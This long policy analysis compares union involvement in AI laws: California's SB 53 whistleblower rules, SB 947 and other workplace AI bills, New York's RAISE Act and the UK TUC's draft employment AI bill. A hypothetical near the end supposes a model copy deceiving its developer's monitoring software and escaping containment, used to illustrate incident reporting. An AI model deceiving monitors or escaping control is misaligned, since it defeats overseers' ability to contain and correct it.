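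The timing of union support is slight evidence against the idea that unions backed SB 53 for its labor clauses. In April, the bill consisted almost entirely of whistleblower protection and CalCompute, including a clause about using the existing public workforce, and no union had signed on. By the time two unions appeared on a list of supporters, the bill also included safety frameworks and incident reports. However, unions may file their letters when a bill reaches its second house, as SEIU seems to have done with SB 1047.

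The Iron Workers have backed both of Wiener's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, which makes their absence from one 2024 list of supporters look even more like a clerical error. SAG-AFTRA, which had written to Newsom in support of SB 1047, was sponsoring its own bill on training data. SB 53 was also milder and had fewer opponents, so it had less need of famous supporters.

Anthropic's support meant that a union could back SB 53 without opposing the whole industry. A wish to hold large technology companies to account had united much of the 2024 coalition, but the 2025 coalition included Anthropic, one of the companies the bill regulates. Anthropic argued in its letter that the bill would formalize what leading developers already did and keep them from cutting back on safety disclosures in order to compete. When the committee met again on September 11, Anthropic's lobbyist spoke in support,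 according to CalMatters, and no union did.

### CalCompute's labor seats

Labor's clearest gain in the text of SB 53 is three of the 14 seats on the consortium that would plan CalCompute. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints the three labor members. The other seats go to academics and national laboratories (four), technology experts (four), and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups (three).

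Labor's seats on the consortium and the clause giving priority to the existing public workforce both came from SB 1047, so they don't show that unions won anything new in 2025. Members receive expenses but no pay, and the consortium disbands after writing one report, due by January 1, 2027. As before, none of this happens unless the legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency, which would house the consortium, estimated the cost at $2.5 million. According to the Senate floor analysis, the agency expected to use contract workers because the deadline was so short, even though the plan was meant to favor public employees.

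Still, CalCompute survived every round of cuts, and labor kept its seats partly because nobody in the industry minded them. Olle told the committee in September that this part of the bill had not changed since July. In July, even a lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 53, had said "We love CalCompute".

### How contractors lost their protection

The whistleblower section fared worse. In July it covered anyone who performed services for a large developer, specifically including freelancers, workers from labor contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who dealt with catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside testing firms or their employees from going to the attorney general.

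The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's September 2 text, describes protection for contractors. The September 5 text removed that protection and covered only a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The final amendments also dropped the independent audits planned to start in 2030 and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million.

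The Chamber of Commerce had asked for part of this change. In its July letter, it objected to defining "employee" to include contractors, because this might cause disputes later over who counts as an employee. It suggested a new term, "covered person", for both groups, which would have met that objection and kept contractors protected. It also complained that the section covered too many people. The September amendments left contractors out.

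It is not clear who insisted on that. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the last amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had taken part. The newspaper also reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

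No union spoke at the September 11 hearing, though one might have been expected to object, because temporary and freelance workers are the hardest for unions to protect by contract. The new text had appeared only late the week before. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy are on that day's list of supporters, but both later told the San Francisco Public Press that they were unhappy with the narrower protections. The three labor bodies may have felt the same, or may not have read the new text in time.

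### A contractor and an engineer find a danger

Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model. A contractor testing it finds that it will give expert-level help with making a lethal virus. An engineer who works on making the model run faster, and has no safety duties, finds the same problem. Both have good reason to think thousands of people could die. Their managers tell them to drop it, and each writes to the attorney general. The company ends the contractor's contract and fires the engineer.

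The table shows where each would stand, with a member of the safety team for comparison.

| Who reports | July text | Final law, if the company has broken no rule | Final law, if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team employee | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer outside the team | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected by older law |
| Contractor | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 | Probably not protected |

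The engineer's protection depends on whether the company has broken a rule. An older statute, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee who reasonably believes that they are reporting a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside safety roles. If the company's published framework promised to hold back any model that failed this test, then releasing the model violates SB 53, and the engineer can safely report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also says that any employee who reports a breach of the law's requirements is protected.

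If the framework made no such promise, the engineer's report is only a warning about a danger, and SB 53 protects those warnings only when they come from covered employees. The engineer should read the framework closely before writing to anyone. The engineer could also tell a colleague on the safety team, though that colleague may not be willing to report the danger.

The contractor is worse off, because the older statute also refers to employees. If the contractor works for an outside testing firm, the law may stop that firm from punishing them, but nothing in SB 53 stops the developer from switching to another firm. Developers hire auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to look for this kind of danger, but the September committee analysis identifies both groups as unprotected by the final text.

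### Whether the protections are illusory

Critics say SB 53 only appears to protect whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press compared the law with federal rules for aviation, cars and railroads and found that it covered fewer people and fewer kinds of danger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. The newspaper also reported that safety problems other than predicted catastrophes become reportable only after someone has died or been injured.

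The critics are right about who is covered, but the law's text does not support the newspaper's claim about timing. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk, so the employee can disclose the danger before anyone is hurt. The mistake probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm. That definition determines what companies must report and which employees are covered, but it does not limit what a covered employee may disclose.

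Rosenberg's crystal ball remark is an exaggeration for the same reason, since an employee needs only a reasonable belief and doesn't have to prove anything to the attorney general. But the minimum size of the risk is a real obstacle. If a safety tester expects a model to help kill twenty people, that risk is below the threshold, and the tester is protected only if the company has also broken a law.

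Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for its lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive lawsuits. The law does let a court order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

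Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version as a balance. He told the San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Wiener described the law as a bold step because it protects people who report unsafe but legal practices. The newspaper pointed out that other safety-critical industries have had such protections for years.

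Gandhi's reply is hard to reconcile with the letter that the sponsors and their allies sent the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. They wrote that AI workers needed special protection because so little law governs AI that dangerous behavior might be legal. That reasoning applies equally to the engineer and the contractor. "Illusory" is about right for the contractor but too strong for someone on the safety team, who can now report a danger that breaks no law.

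The bill also tested what its sponsors would do for workers, and the result was mixed. Under pressure from companies, they accepted a version that gave up most of the protection a union would care about. But in the same week they also gave up the independent audits that safety groups badly wanted, so they weren't sacrificing labor's interests to save their own.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there are no official figures yet on how it has worked. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous, and the underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public may therefore learn about a fired whistleblower only if that person sues or talks to a reporter.

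Outsiders can at least read the frameworks and transparency reports and compare them with what the companies do. Enforcement depends on the attorney general's office, which expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The office said it could not do the work without extra money. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to amend the law, so the contractor and the engineer can't count on him to fix their problem.

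### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a few months before California passed SB 53. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. It was stricter in some respects. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 usually allows, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

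The committee's staff also wrote that the RAISE Act protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers, with fines of $10,000 per violation. This may describe an earlier draft, because the staff cited an early print of the bill. In July they had relied on the same print to say that the bill required independent audits, and the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist told the committee then that the version New York passed had no such requirement. The protection for contractors may also have been removed before the bill passed.

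Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI lobbied her to bring it closer to California's law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. So did Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Citing City & State New York, the newspaper reports that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, resisted, and the newspaper says they kept the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability. It doesn't give the final fines. New York's original bill had set them at $30 million, compared with $1 million in California's law.

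New York ended up relying on an existing general state law to protect whistleblowers. It covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the newspaper, the danger does not have to threaten 50 people, and the employee does not have to work on the safety team. The engineer whom California's law did not protect would have a good case in New York. The contractor's case would depend on whether New York law treats contractors as employees.

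It is unclear whether New York's unions took a side on the RAISE Act. The San Francisco Public Press's account of the fight over the bill names the companies, the political fund, the governor and the bill's two authors, but no union. However, the newspaper was writing mainly about California's whistleblowers and had little reason to list the bill's supporters in Albany.

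## California's workplace AI bills, 2025 to 2026

California unions' support for the frontier bills consisted of a few names on lists of supporters, a two-word statement at a hearing and a letter from SAG-AFTRA. They worked much harder on bills about AI in the workplace, proposing the bills, sending witnesses and holding rallies. They also told Governor Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom still vetoed their first attempt.

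### SB 7 and its veto

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, carried SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025. It would have regulated "automated decision systems", meaning software that turns data about people into a score, a classification or a recommendation. Employers would have had to notify workers and job applicants in writing before and after using such a system on them. The California Federation of Labor Unions regarded the bill as its own. In 2026 its lobbyist told senators that it was "only fitting" to bring the bill back, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026).

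The Assembly weakened SB 7 before passing it. One committee removed a ban on software that predicts how workers will behave, and a later amendment removed workers' right to sue. Ashley Hoffman, the California Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist, said afterward that the two sides "got pretty close at the end", though the Chamber never dropped its opposition.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He wrote that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. He also objected to a rule against relying mainly on customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, he wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked before adding a law.

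A year before he vetoed SB 7, Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how companies use AI, which is what SB 7 regulated. His first objection to SB 7 was consistent with his earlier veto, since both times he complained that the rules applied to harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. His point about the privacy rules was weaker. By his own description, those rules would help workers understand how software used their data, but SB 7 was also meant to keep software from firing workers without human review.

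### How SB 947 works

McNerney and the federation tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which the Teamsters co-sponsored. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on September 30.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers public and private employers. It bars them outright from using an automated decision system to break labor, safety or civil rights law, to infer a protected characteristic such as religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights.

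Because the final wording of that last ban uses "and", it seems to let employers predict where workers might organize, as long as they don't then punish anyone for organizing. In June the bill still had "or", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and that wording seemed to rule out such predictions. The committee's staff described a product that makes them, Perceptryx, which offers employers a "Union Vulnerability Index".

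For discipline and dismissal, the law sets out a procedure:

1. An employer may not rely solely on the software. If it relies on the software "primarily", it must follow the remaining steps.
2. A human must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the software's output, or other evidence such as personnel files, a supervisor's evaluation or interviews with witnesses.
3. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
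4. When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice states that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human checked the result, and it names someone to contact.
5. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and go to court. The attorney general and local prosecutors can also enforce the law, but workers cannot sue under it, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that wrongly fired 200 people this way might owe $100,000 if each firing counted as one violation. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees.

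An employer owes the employee a review and a notice only if it relied "primarily" on the software, a word the law doesn't define. An employer that decides its manager's opinion counted for more than the software's score owes neither. The law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the state shows that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a fired employee who never received a notice may not know there is anything to report.

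The federation's lobbyist told senators that a system in Amazon's warehouses flags workers who exceed their allotted time off by even a few minutes, and that it reportedly generates the paperwork to fire them. Under SB 947, someone would have to check the time records before a manager could sign that paperwork. This should protect workers from software errors, such as being confused with a colleague, but an employer could still fire someone who really had gone a few minutes over.

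### What the unions gave up

The Chamber of Commerce complained in April that SB 947 was broader than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and it was right on several points. The unions had restored provisions they lost in 2025, but most of those provisions were removed again by the end of August.

| Subject | SB 947 in April | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
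| What triggers a human review | Software assists in the decision | The employer relies primarily on software |
| The review | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned | No general ban |
| Using personal data to set pay | Banned unless the employer can justify it | No rule |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
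| Lawsuits by workers or their union | Allowed | Not allowed |

Some of these changes answered reasonable objections. Hoffman had asked senators to imagine software that repeatedly reports an employee for speeding on a forklift. The employee drives carefully while a manager watches, and the reports start again once the manager leaves. She feared the employer could not corroborate the reports and so could never discipline the driver. Under the final text, the employer can rely on the forklift's own speed records.

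Other changes hurt the workers the federation had said it wanted to help. Its April letter described nurses who get shifts through the ShiftKey app, where an algorithm sets their pay, and Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors who can lose their work automatically after late deliveries. The signed law has no rule on pay and does not cover contractors.

The bill may not even cover the case Senate staff used to explain it. In 2018 the BBC reported that a Mr. Diallo's entry pass stopped working because a former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The system then locked him out of everything else, security escorted him from the building, and he lost three weeks' pay before anyone worked out why. Diallo seems to have been on a fixed contract, so he may not have counted as an employee. A personnel system that acts on a missing renewal is probably not an automated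 decision system under the bill either, because it doesn't score or classify anyone.

Contractors also lost their protection in SB 53 late in the session, and the safety groups sponsoring that bill accepted the change. Unions accepted the same loss in their own bill, SB 947, so the safety groups' decision is weaker evidence that they cared less about workers than a union would. Employers resist covering contractors in almost any bill, and Uber and Lyft argued that SB 947 would conflict with the law that lets their drivers unionize as contractors.

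The unions kept a provision that lets a union contract waive SB 947 if the contract does so explicitly and gives workers some other protection from management by algorithm. A union can therefore offer an employer relief from the law in exchange for something its members want more. Cities and counties objected that this could make essential systems, such as those used in health care, a subject of contract negotiations.

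The bill Newsom signed addressed his main complaints about SB 7. It required no notices before use, imposed no duties toward job applicants, set no limit on customer ratings, and left the privacy agency's rules in force. It also included the provision the unions cared about most, a human check on firings.

### The other bills Newsom signed

Newsom signed five union-sponsored AI bills on September 30, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The federation sponsored four of them, three with the Teamsters, and the California Nurses Association sponsored the fifth. The table covers all five except SB 947, using Senate staff summaries from April and descriptions by the federation and others after the signing.

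| Bill | Sponsors | In April | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951 | Federation | 90 days' notice before technology displaces workers | Information about AI in existing layoff notices, and a state study |
| AB 1883 | Federation, Teamsters | A ban on surveillance tools that recognize faces, gaits or emotions, with exceptions | A ban on AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system |
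| AB 1331 | Federation, Teamsters | No surveillance in private, off-duty areas | No surveillance in bathrooms |
| AB 1979 | Nurses Association | No AI for work that needs a licensed professional's judgment | Licensed professionals remain the decision-makers |

SB 951 addresses the fear of mass unemployment most directly, but it was cut back heavily. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it now adds information to notices that employers already had to give before large layoffs, relocations and closures. A company that replaces six clerks with software won't have to tell the state anything new. The law applies only when AI wholly or substantially causes the job losses, and employers may be slow to admit that it did. The study could still help unions, which have little official data on how AI affects hiring.

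AB 1883 may help workers such as Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. She told CalMatters that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software designed to score her empathy. Opponents described the bill as much broader. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) warned that the bill would severely restrict productivity monitoring and that employees could sue. The labor federation had reason to make its victory sound large, so its narrower account of what the law bans is probably more reliable.

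Newsom had signed several other union-sponsored bills earlier in September. One prevents California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A third, from the Communications Workers of America, gives customers a human service representative within 15 minutes of asking for one.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor leaders had pressed him to approve. The seven presumably include some of those he signed earlier in the month. He vetoed the other two, both meant to protect health care workers. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said labor still had work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare".

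### The effort behind labor's own bills

The federation's testimony shows the difference in effort most clearly. At the SB 53 hearing in July 2025, its lobbyist Ivan Fernandez only registered its support. At the SB 947 hearing the following April, the federation's lobbyist was one of the two main witnesses, and the testimony included a survey, the Amazon warehouses and the nurses on ShiftKey. The transcript names the lobbyist at that hearing as Yvonne Fernandez, quite possibly a mishearing of Ivan Fernandez.

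The other main witness was Shane Gusman of the Teamsters, who also spoke for five other unions. He described truck cameras that report drivers as drowsy when they have only turned to look at someone who might step into the road. The Teamsters see SB 947 as part of a wider campaign on automation that includes bills, such as the one in Massachusetts, to keep a human operator in every autonomous vehicle.

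Unions kept campaigning after the legislature voted. Around Labor Day, they were urging Newsom to sign the bills and workers rallied in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026). Labor leaders had been telling him since February that the bills would affect their support for a presidential run. After he signed, an AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement, so the federation could still offer one later.

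Unions made no comparable threat over SB 1047 or SB 53. This is weak evidence that they were insincere about frontier safety, because any union would put its members' jobs first. But the contrast shows how much they could have done for those bills if they had considered them equally urgent. A federation that supports a safety group will not necessarily use its influence with a governor on the group's behalf.

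The evidence behind labor's campaign was uneven. According to the survey from ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write résumés, 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide with no human involved. One survey of this kind can't establish how often software alone fires someone. The principle that humans should be involved was less disputed. Hoffman told senators that she agreed there should be a human in the loop, and that the Chamber's concerns were mostly about when and how.

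### Who backed labor's bills and who stayed silent

A Senate floor analysis from May 2026 has the longest list of positions on SB 947, with 31 supporters and 50 opponents. Most of the supporters were unions and local labor councils. A few digital rights and technology groups also supported the bill, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy, which had also supported SB 53. The opponents were mainly employers and their associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Farm Bureau, cities, counties and school administrators.

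No AI safety group that campaigned for the frontier bills is among the supporters. The absent groups include Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which together sponsored SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute. They are also missing from the April and June lists, and nobody spoke for them at the April hearing. None of them opposed the bill.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are also not named as supporters or opponents of the bill. The technology trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, as did Uber and Lyft. A trade group's opposition does not show what each member thinks, but it allows members to avoid arguing publicly against human review of firings.

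These three lists of SB 947 supporters are poor evidence about any single organization. The Teamsters co-sponsored the bill and testified for it, and the State Building Trades Council spoke for it in April, but neither appears on any of the lists. The June list names only five supporters and omits the federation, which the same document identifies as the bill's sponsor. SEIU California is also missing from all three lists, though it registered support for both SB 1047 and SB 53. Its absence is not good evidence that it worries more about rogue AI than about software firing its members.

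The absence of any one safety group is weak evidence, because the group could have signed a coalition letter, helped in private or supported one of labor's other bills. The absence of all four from three lists and a hearing is better evidence that they did not campaign for SB 947, since a letter of support takes only an afternoon to write. Encode and the Future of Life Institute could reasonably reply that dismissals lie outside their mission and that taking sides would lose them allies in business. Economic Security California Action has less of an excuse, because its main concern is economic power and it worked on both frontier bills.

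Legislators did more than the safety groups to connect labor and AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, voted for SB 947 in the Senate's privacy committee. Sen. Jerry McNerney also wrote SB 813, which Newsom signed in the same month as the workplace bills. It creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

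## The Trades Union Congress's draft AI bill in the United Kingdom

No British government has introduced a frontier AI bill for unions to support or ignore. In April 2024, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, published its own draft, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), which has 52 sections and four schedules. The TUC was free to choose the bill's contents, and it proposed rules for employers.

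### Whitley's bill and the task force

The TUC had spent about four years studying "algorithmic management", in which software does part of a manager's job. In March 2021 it published a report on workers' experiences, a manifesto, and a legal report by the employment barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters. According to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*, Allen and Masters found that existing law did too little about opaque software, discriminatory algorithms, employers' control of data and the lack of consultation.

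Mick Whitley, then a Labour MP, took the manifesto to the House of Commons on May 17, 2023, using a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a bill and seldom leads to a law. His speech, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), began with disinformation, fraud and research suggesting that AI could automate 30 percent of British jobs within 20 years. Whitley said Parliament could not yet deal with all of these problems. His bill would protect only people who worked alongside AI.

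The bill would have made employers consult staff and unions before introducing AI, and given people a right to human review of high-risk decisions. Employers would have had to disprove claims that an algorithm had discriminated, and workers would have gained a right to disconnect outside working hours. Eleven other MPs put their names to the bill, including John McDonnell, who was still pressing for legislation three years later. The bill never became law, but all four proposals reappear in the TUC's draft.

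The TUC set up its task force in September 2023. Allen, Masters and colleagues at the AI Law Consultancy, part of Cloisters Chambers in London, wrote the bill. They revised it after each of an advisory committee's three meetings between September 2023 and February 2024. The committee's chairs were Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. The TUC describes the Minderoo Centre's role as help with administration, but the centre's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) calls the bill co-produced.

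The committee included five unions, MPs from more than one party, several research institutes, the technology trade association TechUK, and CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. None of the organizations the TUC named campaigns mainly against catastrophic risk. The TUC said that the policy was its own and that committee members did not necessarily agree with it, so TechUK's membership does not mean it endorsed the policy.

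The TUC's draft has gaps and errors, although the TUC said in *Launching the TUC's "Ready to Go" AI Bill* that it met the standards of British lawmaking and could quickly become law. Most of the caps on compensation read "£xx". The clause that lets a union complain about a failure to consult refers to sections 198A and 198B of a 1992 act, but the new duty is in section 198C. Government lawyers could quickly correct the references, but ministers would have to choose the missing sums, and employers would fight over them.

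### What employers would have to do first

Most of the draft depends on the term "high-risk decision-making". A decision about an employee, worker or jobseeker counts if the employer uses AI to make or support it and it could have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Unless the employer proves otherwise, the draft presumes that a dozen kinds of decision are high-risk, including those about hiring, pay, hours, discipline and dismissal.

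The word "supports" makes this much broader than California's SB 947, which requires a human review only when an employer relies primarily on software. If a British manager looked at a score and then made up their own mind, the decision would probably still count as supported by AI.

Before using such a system, an employer would have to write a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. This would describe the system, the logic behind its decisions, the personal data it uses and the plan for monitoring its accuracy. It would also identify risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to remove those risks. The employer would share the assessment with staff and discuss it with them at least a month before using the system, then do the same every year. In later years, the employer would also have to record how often human reviewers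 had changed the system's decisions and any harm those decisions had caused at work. The record of changes would be especially useful because reviewers who never change a decision are probably not checking decisions carefully.

An employer would have to consult a recognized union separately, on the same timetable and "with a view to reaching agreement". The TUC based this on the consultation that British employers must already hold before large redundancies. Where there is no recognized union, employee representatives would take its place. The union would have no veto, so an employer could go ahead after a month of consultation even without agreement.

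Unions could also request the data that an employer uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions about their members. A worker who gets a bad score can't tell whether the software gives low scores to everyone or only to part-time staff, but a union with a year of records could find out. The draft's clearest gains for unions as organizations are this right and a clause requiring the equality regulator to consult the TUC, among other bodies, on its guidance.

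The draft gives different groups of people different rights. Its term "worker" covers employees and many people who personally do work under other contracts.

| Right or duty | Who benefits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI systems | Employees, workers, jobseekers | Only as far as reasonably practicable |
| Written explanation of a decision | Employees, workers, jobseekers | Request within three months |
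| Human review of a decision | Employees, workers, jobseekers | Request within six months |
| Limits on emotion recognition | Employees, workers, jobseekers | Only for high-risk decisions that may harm them |
| Consultation through a union | Employees | No veto |
| Protection from unfair dismissal by AI | Employees | The software must be the main reason |
| Right to disconnect | Employees | A collective agreement can change it |
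| Union access to data | Unions, for their members | Anonymous unless members agree; members can opt out |

### Emotions, discrimination and working hours

The TUC calls its clause on emotion recognition a red line. The draft defines emotion recognition as AI that infers attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. The clause would bar employers from using it in high-risk decisions that might reasonably be expected to harm someone. A call center could still run the software if it kept the results out of such decisions, though staff would find it hard to check whether it had.

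The draft would amend the Equality Act 2010 to treat a decision made by an employer's AI system as the employer's own. An employee who had relied on the system would not be personally liable for discrimination. If someone claimed that reliance on AI had led to discrimination, the employer would have to show that neither it nor the software had discriminated.

The employer would have one new defense if it had not built or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination at each stage of the "value chain", and had safeguards in place afterward. The value chain begins with the collection of training data, so a supermarket that bought a hiring tool built on a frontier model would need to know how the model's developer had chosen its data and tested the model. Developers seldom disclose that much. The TUC says the defense will give employers a strong incentive to carry out audits. It might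 also lead them to avoid suppliers that disclose little, which would put some indirect pressure on developers.

The draft bill's right to disconnect would stop employers from requiring employees to answer messages, whether sent by a person or a program, or do any other work outside their normal hours, except in a genuine emergency or under a collective agreement. A tribunal could award up to a day's pay for each day the employer broke this rule. The TUC justifies the right as protection against AI making work more intense, but it would apply equally to workplaces that don't use AI.

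### Enforcement and a gap in the text

Employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, would do most of the enforcement. They could award compensation, including for injured feelings, and recommend changes for the employer to make within a year. An employer at fault for not making them would owe more compensation. Regulators could demand to see risk assessments and registers, and falsifying them would be a crime. A minister could exempt employers with fewer than ten employees from several of the duties. The law would take effect two years after Parliament passed it.

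Under the draft bill, an employer need not explain a decision if an explanation is not reasonably practicable. The section on human review repeats this exception word for word, so on a literal reading an employer could refuse to review a decision because nobody can explain it, even though that is when a worker most needs a review. The repetition looks like a copying error, and a tribunal would make the employer prove that it had complied. The problem matters most for newer models, because large language models are hard enough to explain that some employers might succeed.

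### Why developers have no new duties

The TUC's launch statement, *UK is "losing race against time" to regulate AI in the workplace* (2024), noted that OpenAI and Meta said they were about to release models capable of reasoning and planning. The draft bill would give both companies duties as employers, covering how they treat their British staff and job applicants, but none as developers. In their outline of the bill, Allen and Masters explain that most of the rights and obligations begin when an employer chooses to use AI for high-risk decisions.

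The draft bill touches on developers in a few places. Employers would have to describe the value chain, and the discrimination clauses don't rule out liability for others in the chain under parts of the Equality Act that don't concern work. The draft also allows regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under supervision while some of the act's rules are suspended. Regulators would have to promote "safety, security and robustness", but only in connection with employment. The draft doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a loss of control or be able to shut a model down.

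The TUC cited advances in frontier AI to argue for a workplace law. Five months later, SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, by pointing to deepfakes of its members.

The omission is weak evidence that the TUC did not care about catastrophic risk, because its project had been about managers and workers from the start and the draft came out before any prominent union had endorsed SB 1047. It is better evidence about priorities, since the TUC put four years, two specialist barristers and its affiliates' time into rules for employers, far more than any union has visibly put into a frontier bill.

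### A dismissed picker and a runaway model

Suppose a warehouse in Coventry uses software to score order pickers on speed and recommend dismissals. The software recommends dismissing a woman who has worked there for five months, and her manager approves the dismissal the same morning. She looked slow because her handheld scanner had been losing its connection, but nobody checked.

Under the TUC draft, the company should have assessed the system and consulted its staff, and any recognized union, at least a month before using it. The dismissed picker can ask in writing for an explanation, which the company must normally provide within 28 days. She can then ask for a review by a trained person with the power to reverse the decision, again within 28 days. She should ask for the explanation first, because the company no longer has to explain a decision once it has reviewed it. The picker may get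 her job back if the reviewer looks at the scanner's records.

If she doesn't, she can go to a tribunal. Her dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason was unfair reliance on the software. The company has to show that its reliance was fair, and the tribunal must consider how far it followed the rules on assessment, consultation, explanation and review. She doesn't need a minimum length of service. She can also ask for interim relief, which can keep her wages coming until the tribunal decides.

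She has a strong case if the company skipped the risk assessment or ignored the scanner. If the company followed every step, the scanner worked, and she was slow, she would probably lose, because the draft doesn't prohibit dismissing someone on a computer's advice.

A frontier safety law like California's SB 53 would not help a worker in Coventry who loses her job because of scoring software, even if the software runs on a frontier model. Such laws address catastrophic risks, and the loss of one job doesn't qualify.

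Suppose the model's developer, a large company in California, discovers that a copy of the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software and has escaped the computers meant to contain it. This happened in ordinary use and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the company must report the incident to the state or risk a penalty.

The TUC draft does not apply, because no employer has made a decision about a worker. It gives nobody the power to order a shutdown and gives the developer's British engineers no new protection if they report the escape. The Coventry warehouse would have to act only if the model began to affect decisions about the warehouse's staff, and even then it could wait until its next yearly assessment to record any harm.

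Someone who wanted protection from both dangers would therefore need both laws.

### Employers' objections and the TUC's answers

The law firm Linklaters, which advises large employers, said the draft lacked government backing but thought it could prove influential. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* describes the draft as protecting workers "without seeking to be overly prescriptive". *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable*, from the law firm CMS, calls the draft's approach simpler than the EU AI Act's because the draft deals only with high-risk and prohibited uses in employment. It also notes that the draft adopts the government's own five principles for regulating AI and adds a sixth, on equality.

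Many employers would find the draft more prescriptive than Linklaters did. It presumes that setting working hours is a high-risk decision, so a café chain might need to complete a risk assessment and a month of consultation before using AI to plan shifts. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed California's SB 7. The TUC answers that the requirements would apply only to high-risk decisions and that official guidance would clarify the term. The café chain would benefit only if it were willing to defend to a tribunal its judgment that its shift planning was not high-risk.

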